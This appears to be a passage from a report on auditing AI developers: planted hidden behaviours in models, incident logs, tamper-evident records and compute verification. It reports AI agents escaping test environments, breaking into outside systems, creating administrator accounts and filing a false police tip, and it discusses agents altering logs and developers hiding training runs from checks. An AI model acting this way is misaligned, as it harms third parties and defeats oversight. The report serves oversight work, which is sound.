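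With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall. The investigator had no training data to search, which may explain the apparent conflict with the Marks game. The best tool needed more than a customer's access, because ordinary chat products don't let customers give a model raw text to continue.

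The investigator didn't always use the useful tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask a model to continue raw text but had to write the passages itself, it never used the tool. Some tools made its investigations worse by leading it to pursue false clues.

How a behavior was planted greatly affected the investigator's success rate. Averaged across tools, the rate was 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like a future frontier model.

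Allowing ten guesses also makes a success rate look better than it would in a real audit, where nine wrong accusations would be a serious problem. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on models derived from AuditBench and on an ordinary model with no planted behavior. When the ordinary model was instructed not to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that it had no planted behavior.

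When flaws are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an agent to detect customers who retrain a model for harmful purposes (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, 2025). It caught 50% of harmful retraining jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If one job in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 jobs would produce 50 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

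### Estimating what the auditors missed

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real flaws the auditors didn't find. Suppose an oversight body adds 20 weaknesses to a test copy of a developer's safeguards. The auditors find 14 of them, plus 21 weaknesses that nobody planted. They caught 70% of the planted flaws, so if they are equally good at finding real ones, the 21 are about 70% of the total:

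real flaws ≈ 21 ÷ (14/20) = 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30

About nine real flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging some and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the method for software bugs in the early 1970s.

Twenty planted flaws is a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%, which implies a total of between 25 and 44 real flaws. That range allows only for luck in finding the planted flaws, and including luck in finding the real ones would widen it somewhat.

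The estimate is too low if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones. If the auditors catch 70% of the planted flaws but only 35% of the real ones, there are 60 real flaws, and 39 remain instead of nine. Planting more flaws doesn't correct this error. With 1,000 planted flaws and 700 finds, the estimated range would shrink to between 29 and 31, so the auditors would be very confident in an estimate that was half the true number.

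AuditBench suggests how large this error could be. An auditor who found 21 real flaws would estimate a total of 41 using the catch rate for the easiest models, and 95 using the rate for the hardest. False alarms cause the opposite error by making the estimate too high. If six of the 21 "real" flaws turn out to be harmless, the estimate falls from 30 to about 21.

If the auditors find no real flaws, the formula gives zero whatever the catch rate, but the catch rate still affects how much the clean result should reassure anyone. Suppose there was a 10% chance before the audit that the model had one serious hidden flaw. If auditors who catch 70% of such flaws find nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. If they catch only 22%, it falls only to about 8%.

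### Making planted flaws realistic

Most planted flaws are added by briefly training a finished model on data that is all about the flaw. Real flaws would more likely develop gradually, alongside everything else the model learns. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

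The success of tools that read internal activity still varied greatly with the training method. In the most realistic version, the researchers repeated part of a model's original training with the quirk mixed into the data, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to read. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were usually even harder to detect. For these tools at least, the usual way of planting flaws seems to inflate catch rates.

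Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that the model reliably shows the planted behavior, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its writing and internal activity otherwise look normal. In one published set of models, the written reasoning scored only 46.7% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the original model's. An auditor might notice that such a model was odd without learning anything about its flaw.

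Wang and colleagues got better results by training on pairs of good and bad answers rather than on examples to copy. They also averaged the altered weights with the original ones, which weakens the flaw a little but repairs much of the damage. Auditors using one common tool found the planted behavior more easily in the less damaged models. Realism can therefore make a flaw easier or harder to find, so a researcher can't just assume the catch rate is too high and adjust it downward.

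These checks compare models with planted flaws to normal models, because nobody has a collection of real hidden objectives to compare them with. Until somebody does, the best an oversight body can do is plant each flaw in several ways and report both the lowest and the average catch rate.

### Blind tests of laboratories

For decades, medical and forensic laboratories have checked their work against known answers. In a proficiency test, an outside organizer sends a laboratory samples whose contents the organizer knows, then scores the results. Staff usually know these samples are tests, but in a blind test the sample is disguised as ordinary patient blood or evidence.

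A test that isn't disguised can greatly overstate everyday accuracy. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) described a blind study by the US Centers for Disease Control of 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 11% to 94% on samples that contained barbiturates, and from 19% to 100% on those with amphetamines. False positives were mostly rarer, but one laboratory reported methadone in 66% of the samples that had none. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. These results are old and are weak evidence about drug testing today.

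Blind tests are still uncommon in forensic science. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, about 10% of publicly funded US crime laboratories used them in 2014, while nearly all used open tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center is an exception. Hundl and colleagues (2020) reported that its quality staff submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests.

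The error rates in Houston were much lower than in the drug study. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) examined 144 blind cases containing 376 fingerprints and found no case in which an examiner matched a print to the wrong person, though other kinds of error were more common. In a similar study of firearms evidence, Neuman and colleagues (2022) found no wrong conclusions among 570. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. An AI auditor could also avoid errors by answering "inconclusive", so anyone scoring auditors on planted flaws should count those answers separately.

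A blind sample can catch errors that a back-check (a second measurement by someone else) could miss, because two people can make the same mistake. But blind samples are harder to disguise in AI. A crime laboratory handles thousands of cases a year and won't notice one more, while an AI auditor may examine only a few models. The planted model would have to be one of several checkpoints in a real audit, and since the developer holds the weights, some of its staff would probably have to help make the model and keep the secret.

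## Logs and incident records

Planted flaws measure how well auditors search, but to find out what a developer's models have done, auditors need records made at the time. A log is a record that a computer system writes automatically as events happen, such as a list of every command an AI agent ran. An incident record is a file that staff open once they decide that something serious happened.

A good log can show that an event happened, when it happened and how the company responded. For example, OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about its research systems on 27 June 2026, and that staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. An auditor with the original entries could confirm each step. But no log can prove that nothing else happened, because it may not cover every system, somebody may have deleted entries, or staff may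 have read an entry without recognizing what it meant.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations. A misconfiguration had connected the models' simulated test environments to the internet. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

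Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious actions that models took on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site.

| Event | Who found it, and from which record | Time from event to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, from activity on its own systems; OpenAI made the link on 20 July by comparing records with Hugging Face | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
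| Claude models entered three organizations' systems, from April | Anthropic, from a review of 141,006 test runs, on 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems, January | Anthropic, from transcripts it was gathering for METR, in August | About 7 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip, 18 July | Anthropic, looking into its evaluations and internal use, on 28 September | 72 days |

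The people affected often didn't know. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their website's records but found it only after Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their system had marked it as spam. According to the dates in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after Claude sent it and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

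Hugging Face detected the incident and published a notice on 16 July, but the software developer Simon Willison points out that it didn't yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a new alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could identify the incident from its own part of the evidence.

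OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. An alert on 5 July led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of a system in the research environment. Staff made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An auditor who checked only whether the monitoring worked would have found working alerts and missed that nobody had connected the warnings.

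### What the company logs

The auditor should first list every setting in which the developer's models run and find out which log covers each one. The list would include customer products, internal coding agents, training, the developer's own evaluations, and evaluations that partners run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its security work that year had overlooked evaluations, especially those in partners' environments. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward.

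Even a company that looks hard for its own incidents can work from an incomplete list. Anthropic's first search missed a set of test runs with internet access. Staff came across them, and so uncovered an incident, only while preparing files for METR's outside review. OpenAI had a similar problem with running models. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they shut down another checkpoint from that family. An auditor should compare the developer's list with one made for a different purpose, such as partners' invoices or network records.

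The auditor can also test the logs' coverage. For example, the auditor could run 20 harmless sessions in each setting, include a unique phrase in every session, and ask staff to find them all in the logs. If staff can find only 17 of the 20 from a partner's environment, the log can't support a claim that nothing went wrong there. The auditor should also ask how long the company keeps each log. If the company had deleted test transcripts after six months, it could not have found the January incident in August.

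A model's written account of its actions may be wrong, so the auditor needs log entries that record the commands the model ran and the network connections it made.

### Whether anyone can change the log

Entries are good evidence only if nobody can alter or delete them without leaving a trace. The usual technique is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 200, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 201. Deleting an entry breaks the chain in the same way.

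A hash chain isn't enough if the developer controls the whole log, because the developer could edit entry 200 and recalculate every later hash. To guard against that, the developer sends the newest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, say once an hour. The outsider can't learn anything useful about the contents from the hash. Months later, the auditor recalculates the chain and compares it with the outsider's copies. With hourly hashes, the developer has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

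An auditor can test a log's tampering check by asking an employee with the highest level of access to change one entry in a test log and delete another. The check should detect both. It can't detect events the system never logged or entries that were false from the start.

AI agents, as well as the developer's staff, might tamper with a log. During the first hours of its response on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. An agent with administrator access to a system might be able to rewrite the records stored there. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four cases, but that finding is only as reliable as the records it is based on. Logs should therefore go straight to machines that the agents can't reach, and the auditor should check that they do.

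### What a random sample can establish

A small random sample will almost always miss rare events, as in the earlier example of ten incidents in 10 million sessions, so companies use software to search for them. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

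Finding all four incidents is encouraging but doesn't prove much. A search that detects only half of incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistake as the model it reviews. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying one, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

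The auditor can check the search by reading a random sample of the transcripts that Claude reviewed and dismissed. Suppose the auditor reads 300 and agrees with every dismissal. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 9.2 million dismissals, or 92,000, could still be wrong, so the sample can't rule out missed incidents. But if the auditor disagrees with even three of the 300, the developer should probably repeat the search. Transcripts that the first scan didn't pick out need a separate sample, because Claude never reviewed them.

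The auditor should sample dismissed alerts separately. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. For any of these samples, the auditor should pick entries at random after the developer has sent its latest hash to the outsider, so that nobody can alter the chosen entries first.

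### Tracing reports into the log and out again

An auditor can look for omissions by collecting reports from outside the company and checking whether each appears in the log. For example, on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. An auditor could check whether Anthropic's incident records include this and, if so, when staff entered it and how serious they judged it.

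If the log contains the activity but staff never opened an incident record, detection or judgment failed. If the log has no trace of the activity, either the logging failed or the report is wrong. Precise details make it much easier to match a report to a log. Hugging Face had credentials and a server name to compare, and the police knew the tip had arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. An auditor can still use a report that doesn't name a model by checking it against the logs of several developers.

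The auditor then works in the other direction, starting with the incident records and checking whether the company publicly disclosed every incident its own rules required it to, and whether it got the facts right. Anthropic has promised clear criteria for what it will publish and when, which would give an auditor a standard for checking its disclosures.

A disclosure can report the facts correctly but explain them badly. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation because it now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. An auditor who had the transcripts in July could have confirmed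 the dates and the damage and warned readers that the explanation was weakly supported.

Early disclosures will often be incomplete. A week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services during the incident. The auditor should check when staff learned the new fact and how soon the company published it. The auditor should not treat every correction as evidence of a cover-up, because that would encourage companies to delay disclosure until they know everything.

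Some disclosures leave out what an outsider would need to check them. In its October report, Anthropic didn't name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That seems reasonable, but readers have to trust the company's account. An auditor could get the names in confidence and write to the organizations directly, as a financial auditor writes to a bank.

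### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Suppose a company's records list 40 incidents in a year, outsiders have independently listed 15, and 10 incidents appear on both lists. The company caught 10 of the 15 that outsiders knew about, or two-thirds. If it also caught two-thirds of all the others, then

all incidents ≈ 40 ÷ (10/15) = 60

The two lists together contain 45 different incidents, so about 15 are on neither. This estimate uses the same arithmetic as the one from planted flaws, with the outsiders' list in place of the planted flaws. Because the numbers are small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from the 45 already known to about 75, even if the method's assumptions hold.

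The main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. This is usually false because some incidents are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that 100 incidents really happened, of which 16 were conspicuous and 84 were quiet:

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the company's list | 12 | 28 | 40 |
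| On the outsiders' list | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| On both | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Estimate | 16 | 84 | 60 |
| True number | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The method gives the right answer for each type of incident separately, but it gives 60 when the auditor combines them. Conspicuous incidents make up most of the overlap, which makes the company look better at finding quiet ones than it is. An auditor should therefore estimate each type separately when there are enough overlapping cases, but the "quiet" column has only one, which is far too few to rely on.

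One list can also include incidents copied from the other. The Philadelphia police would have had no record of an AI incident if Anthropic hadn't told them about it. If four of the ten shared incidents were on the outsiders' list only for that reason, the auditor should remove them from that list. This leaves 11 outside reports, six of which match, and the estimate rises to about 73.

Other problems make the estimate too high. Outsiders may mostly see incidents involving customers, while the company's records mostly cover internal testing, so the lists overlap less than they would by chance. Journalists may look for incidents that the company hasn't disclosed. The auditor may also fail to recognize that two entries describe the same event, especially when the victim doesn't know whose model was involved. If the auditor misses two of the ten matches, the estimate rises to 75.

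For AI incidents, the errors that make the estimate too low are probably larger than those that make it too high. Many incidents leave no trace that an outsider would recognize, and if the company's monitors can't detect them either, they can't appear on either list. It makes sense to treat 60 as a rough minimum.

### Few incidents or few reports

A low incident count can mean that a developer's models behave well or that the developer doesn't look hard for incidents. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 100 and detects 10%. The first will report 36 and the second 10, so the safer company will look more than three times worse.

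Anthropic's incident count rose from three to four in August because the company searched more transcripts, and the additional incident was older than the others. Anthropic began searching only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed in September six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models. Nobody can tell from these figures which company's models behave better, because the companies may have searched different records and counted different things.

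An auditor should therefore publish the incident count alongside the number of sessions, the share of sessions the company logged, and the share of staged incidents its monitors caught. Customers and regulators who punish a company just for a high count give it a reason to search less for incidents.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report must give the incident's date, why it qualifies as critical, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

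The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The false tip in Philadelphia fits none of these categories. Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face break-in fits the last.

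The deadline also starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its logs would rarely have anything to report. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after finding the tip, so it would have met a 15-day deadline even though 81 days had passed since the event.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reports to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

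The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice under the act sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

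The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July, would require developers to report only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for it, but that break-in began in a structured test, so developers might not have to report a similar one.

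A regulator needs something to compare developers' incident reports with. California lets members of the public file reports through the same system, which could give the state a second list of incidents and a way to estimate what is missing. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and it would lose most of the benefit if it left them unread. It could also check developers' reports against victims' breach notices, developers' blog posts, and what the same developer told New York or the EU. A developer's reports to different regulators aren't independent, but an incident that appears in only one of them is worth asking about.

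Insiders can also report incidents. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside evaluation providers from retaliation. This is a serious gap because evaluators may see incidents that the developer has missed or would prefer not to report. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that an outside partner had built.

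The public will be able to check very little of this. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions for legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the law requires its figures to be anonymous and combined. If the state publishes a total of three incidents without describing how thoroughly developers searched, readers won't be able to tell whether few incidents occurred or few were reported.

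## Compute records

A developer can leave a system out of its logs but still needs chips to run it. A large set of AI chips costs billions of dollars and draws as much electricity as a town, so using computing power, or compute, leaves records outside the company. Chipmakers have sales records, utilities have meter readings, and cloud providers, which rent out chips, have bills. The developer has the job schedule, which shows which program ran on which chips and for how long.

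An auditor can use compute records to check how large a training run was, whether the developer carried out a run it didn't declare, whether it kept a promise to pause or slow down, and how much compute went to safety work. A declared run is the easiest to check because the auditor knows where to look. To find an undeclared one, the auditor has to account for everything the chips did.

### The size of a training run

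Training compute is a count of operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. One way to estimate it starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights. For each training token, the model performs about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. A model with 1 trillion weights that trains on 50 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the weights used.

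The other way starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, and utilization is the share of that maximum the chips achieve in practice. If 100,000 chips with a speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization, they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

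Doing both calculations is useful because they draw on different records. Suppose the job schedule shows 100,000 chips in use for 90 days, but the declared weights and tokens account for only 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Utilization would then be about 19%, below the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large runs. Either the run was unusually inefficient or the chips were used for something else much of the time.

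Chip speed is easy to get wrong because it depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so assuming the wrong format doubles or halves the compute estimate. Outsiders often have to guess the format, the number of chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend a factor of 3 in either direction for its most confident estimates and a factor of 31 for speculative ones, such as its estimate for GPT-4.

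The formula based on weights can also miss compute when a model trains on its own output. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and then trains on the best ten. Writing takes about two operations per weight for each token, so training on the ten accounts for less than a quarter of the total compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count the compute used to write all 100 answers, unless the data is publicly accessible.

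The European Commission allows developers to leave out evaluations, red-teaming and experiments whose results they discard when they count training compute. This is reasonable because such work doesn't directly make the model more capable. But a developer could hide training by labeling it as evaluation, so the auditor should open a random sample of the jobs with that label and check what they did.

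### What a 10% gap could hide

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The 100,000 chips in the example could perform that many operations in under three days.

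Suppose the developer's records account for 90% of what those chips did over the 90 days. The other 10% would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or three times the EU threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, an auditor would need records that account for all but about 3% of the chips' time. Breakdowns and maintenance could easily take up that much, so even an honest developer would need good records of when its chips were out of service.

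The European Commission accepts estimates of a model's training compute that are within 30% of the reported figure. On a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that allows an error of about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An error of that size hardly matters for deciding whether the declared model is over the threshold, because the model is far above it, but it is large enough to cover nine undeclared runs of 10²⁵ operations each.

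An auditor can avoid most of this error by balancing chip-hours instead of operations, because recording that a job occupied 1,000 chips for 24 hours doesn't require an estimate of utilization. The number of chips should come from the sellers' invoices and a count of serial numbers, and the job schedule should show how the developer used them. Electricity use provides a rough check on the schedule. If the schedule lists 30,000 of the 100,000 chips as idle but the meter shows the site at nearly full load, the schedule is probably wrong.

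The balance must also include chips that the developer rents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run across several cloud providers to splitting bank transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. Each provider sees only its own part, but the developer has to pay all of them. An auditor can therefore look for the payments in the developer's financial accounts and ask each provider directly for its usage figures.

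### What outsiders can see

Researchers with no access to a developer can estimate how much compute it could have. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group makes such estimates from satellite images, building permits and company statements. AI chips produce so much heat that most modern data centers have large cooling units outside or on the roof. Epoch identifies the type of unit, counts the fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. It uses that figure to work out the power available to the computers, and then the probable number of chips.

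At one building in Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site's computing equipment at 237 megawatts and its compute at the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips.

Few estimates can be checked so well. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Omaha, that range is about 170 to 330 megawatts. Epoch adjusted its cooling model to fit some of the sites it uses to measure the error, so the error at new sites may be larger. When it mistook one type of cooling for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

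These estimates also describe a site's capacity, and a data center looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. It is often unclear which company is using the chips. Epoch, for example, lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha site. Outside estimates are therefore much better for finding a site that a developer did not declare than for finding a secret training run at a declared one.

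On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. More chips can be traced to an owner than to a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch count that linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

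Small sites are the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten, relying on a single analysis, report that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. Satellites can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is trying to hide it.

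At the speed and utilization in the earlier example, 10,000 chips would take about a month to reach the EU threshold, and 1,000 would take about ten months. A developer with a site too small to find by satellite could therefore train a model that EU regulators would presume to carry systemic risk.

### Shavit's inspection scheme

Much of the later work on verifying training runs builds on a proposal in Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is an early language model). Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that nobody had used a large number of chips to break an agreed rule on training, without seeing companies' secrets. The scheme has four steps:

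1. Governments track every AI chip from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
2. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and records a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in false weights just beforehand.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
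4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial number, look for tampering and collect the hashes. The developer must then produce a transcript of training that would lead to the weights behind each hash.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by finding just one of the chips used in it. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations spread over a year would need about 4,000 H100s running at full speed. If a developer hid those among 100,000 chips, 60 random inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. A smaller run of 10²⁵ operations would require 771 inspections a year for the same chance.

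Shavit estimates that catching training runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. That estimate assumes 10 million chips, but Epoch has since counted 20 million, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

The transcript works as a proof of what data went into the model. Inspectors can check it by picking a few of the intervals between checkpoints, training from the start of each with the declared data, and seeing whether they reach the next checkpoint. They can't repeat the whole run because that would take as much compute as the original. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 intervals and the developer faked 100 of them. Re-running 20 at random would use 2% of the original compute and catch at least one fake about 88% of the time. The developer has to commit to the transcript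 before it learns which intervals the inspectors will choose.

A re-run of training won't match the original exactly, because small rounding differences build up, as they do in evaluations. Inspectors therefore have to accept near matches, and a developer might be able to cheat without the differences becoming large enough to be flagged. The inspectors would also have to do the re-run somewhere that keeps the developer's data and weights secret from them.

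Shavit presented the scheme as unfinished and listed the problems left to solve. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modeling, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor.

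### Re-running declared work

Newer proposals avoid changing the chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose attaching devices to every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. The devices would hash all the traffic and send the auditor only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. Later, the auditor would pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared model and check that it gives the recorded answers.

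If 0.1% of the developer's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there is. The design should make it very hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the cables unnoticed, though it doesn't directly prevent the run itself. If the developer used the secret model inside the building to answer customers, its answers should fail the re-run.

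Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is physically watching the building for hidden connections, and presumably also for people carrying out disks. They leave the problem of exact re-runs to others, and their design does not cover sites that the developer hasn't declared.

Most of this technology is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for re-running work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is a hardware company that builds such systems, so it benefits from demand for them.

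### Pauses, slowdowns and safety budgets

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, as Krywko reported. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it could lose ground to less cautious rivals. Each company would therefore want proof that the others had slowed down too.

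A company that pauses training might hardly change its electricity use, because it will probably keep serving customers and may move the free chips to that work. If it switched off its chips instead, its electricity meter would be enough to confirm the pause.

The current in an individual chip's power supply is more informative. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to permitted activity (answering requests and sitting idle), so that anything unfamiliar would trigger an alarm. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted activity, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

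These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models today. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method depends heavily on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and miss it later. The auditor can test the detector by running known training and seeing whether it is detected, but in one of Kimpson's tests a corrupted detector still recognized ordinary training while missing a disguised form.

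In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, judges that workload verification tools aren't ready to deploy. If countries agreed to pause training now, he thinks they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers run again for permitted work.

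A slowdown is harder to check than a pause because it needs a definition. A developer could keep the compute for each training run constant and still make its models more capable by finding better methods. The experiments that lead to those methods may take a lot of compute, most of which wouldn't count under the EU's definition of training compute. An agreement to slow down would have to cover experiments as well as final training runs. Otherwise, auditors could confirm that everyone had complied while progress continued at the same speed.

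Compute records could help auditors check whether a company kept its promises about safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team leading this work less than a year later. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to records of how a company allocates its compute. With those records and the job schedule, an auditor could add up the chip-hours a safety team used and compare the total with the promised share.

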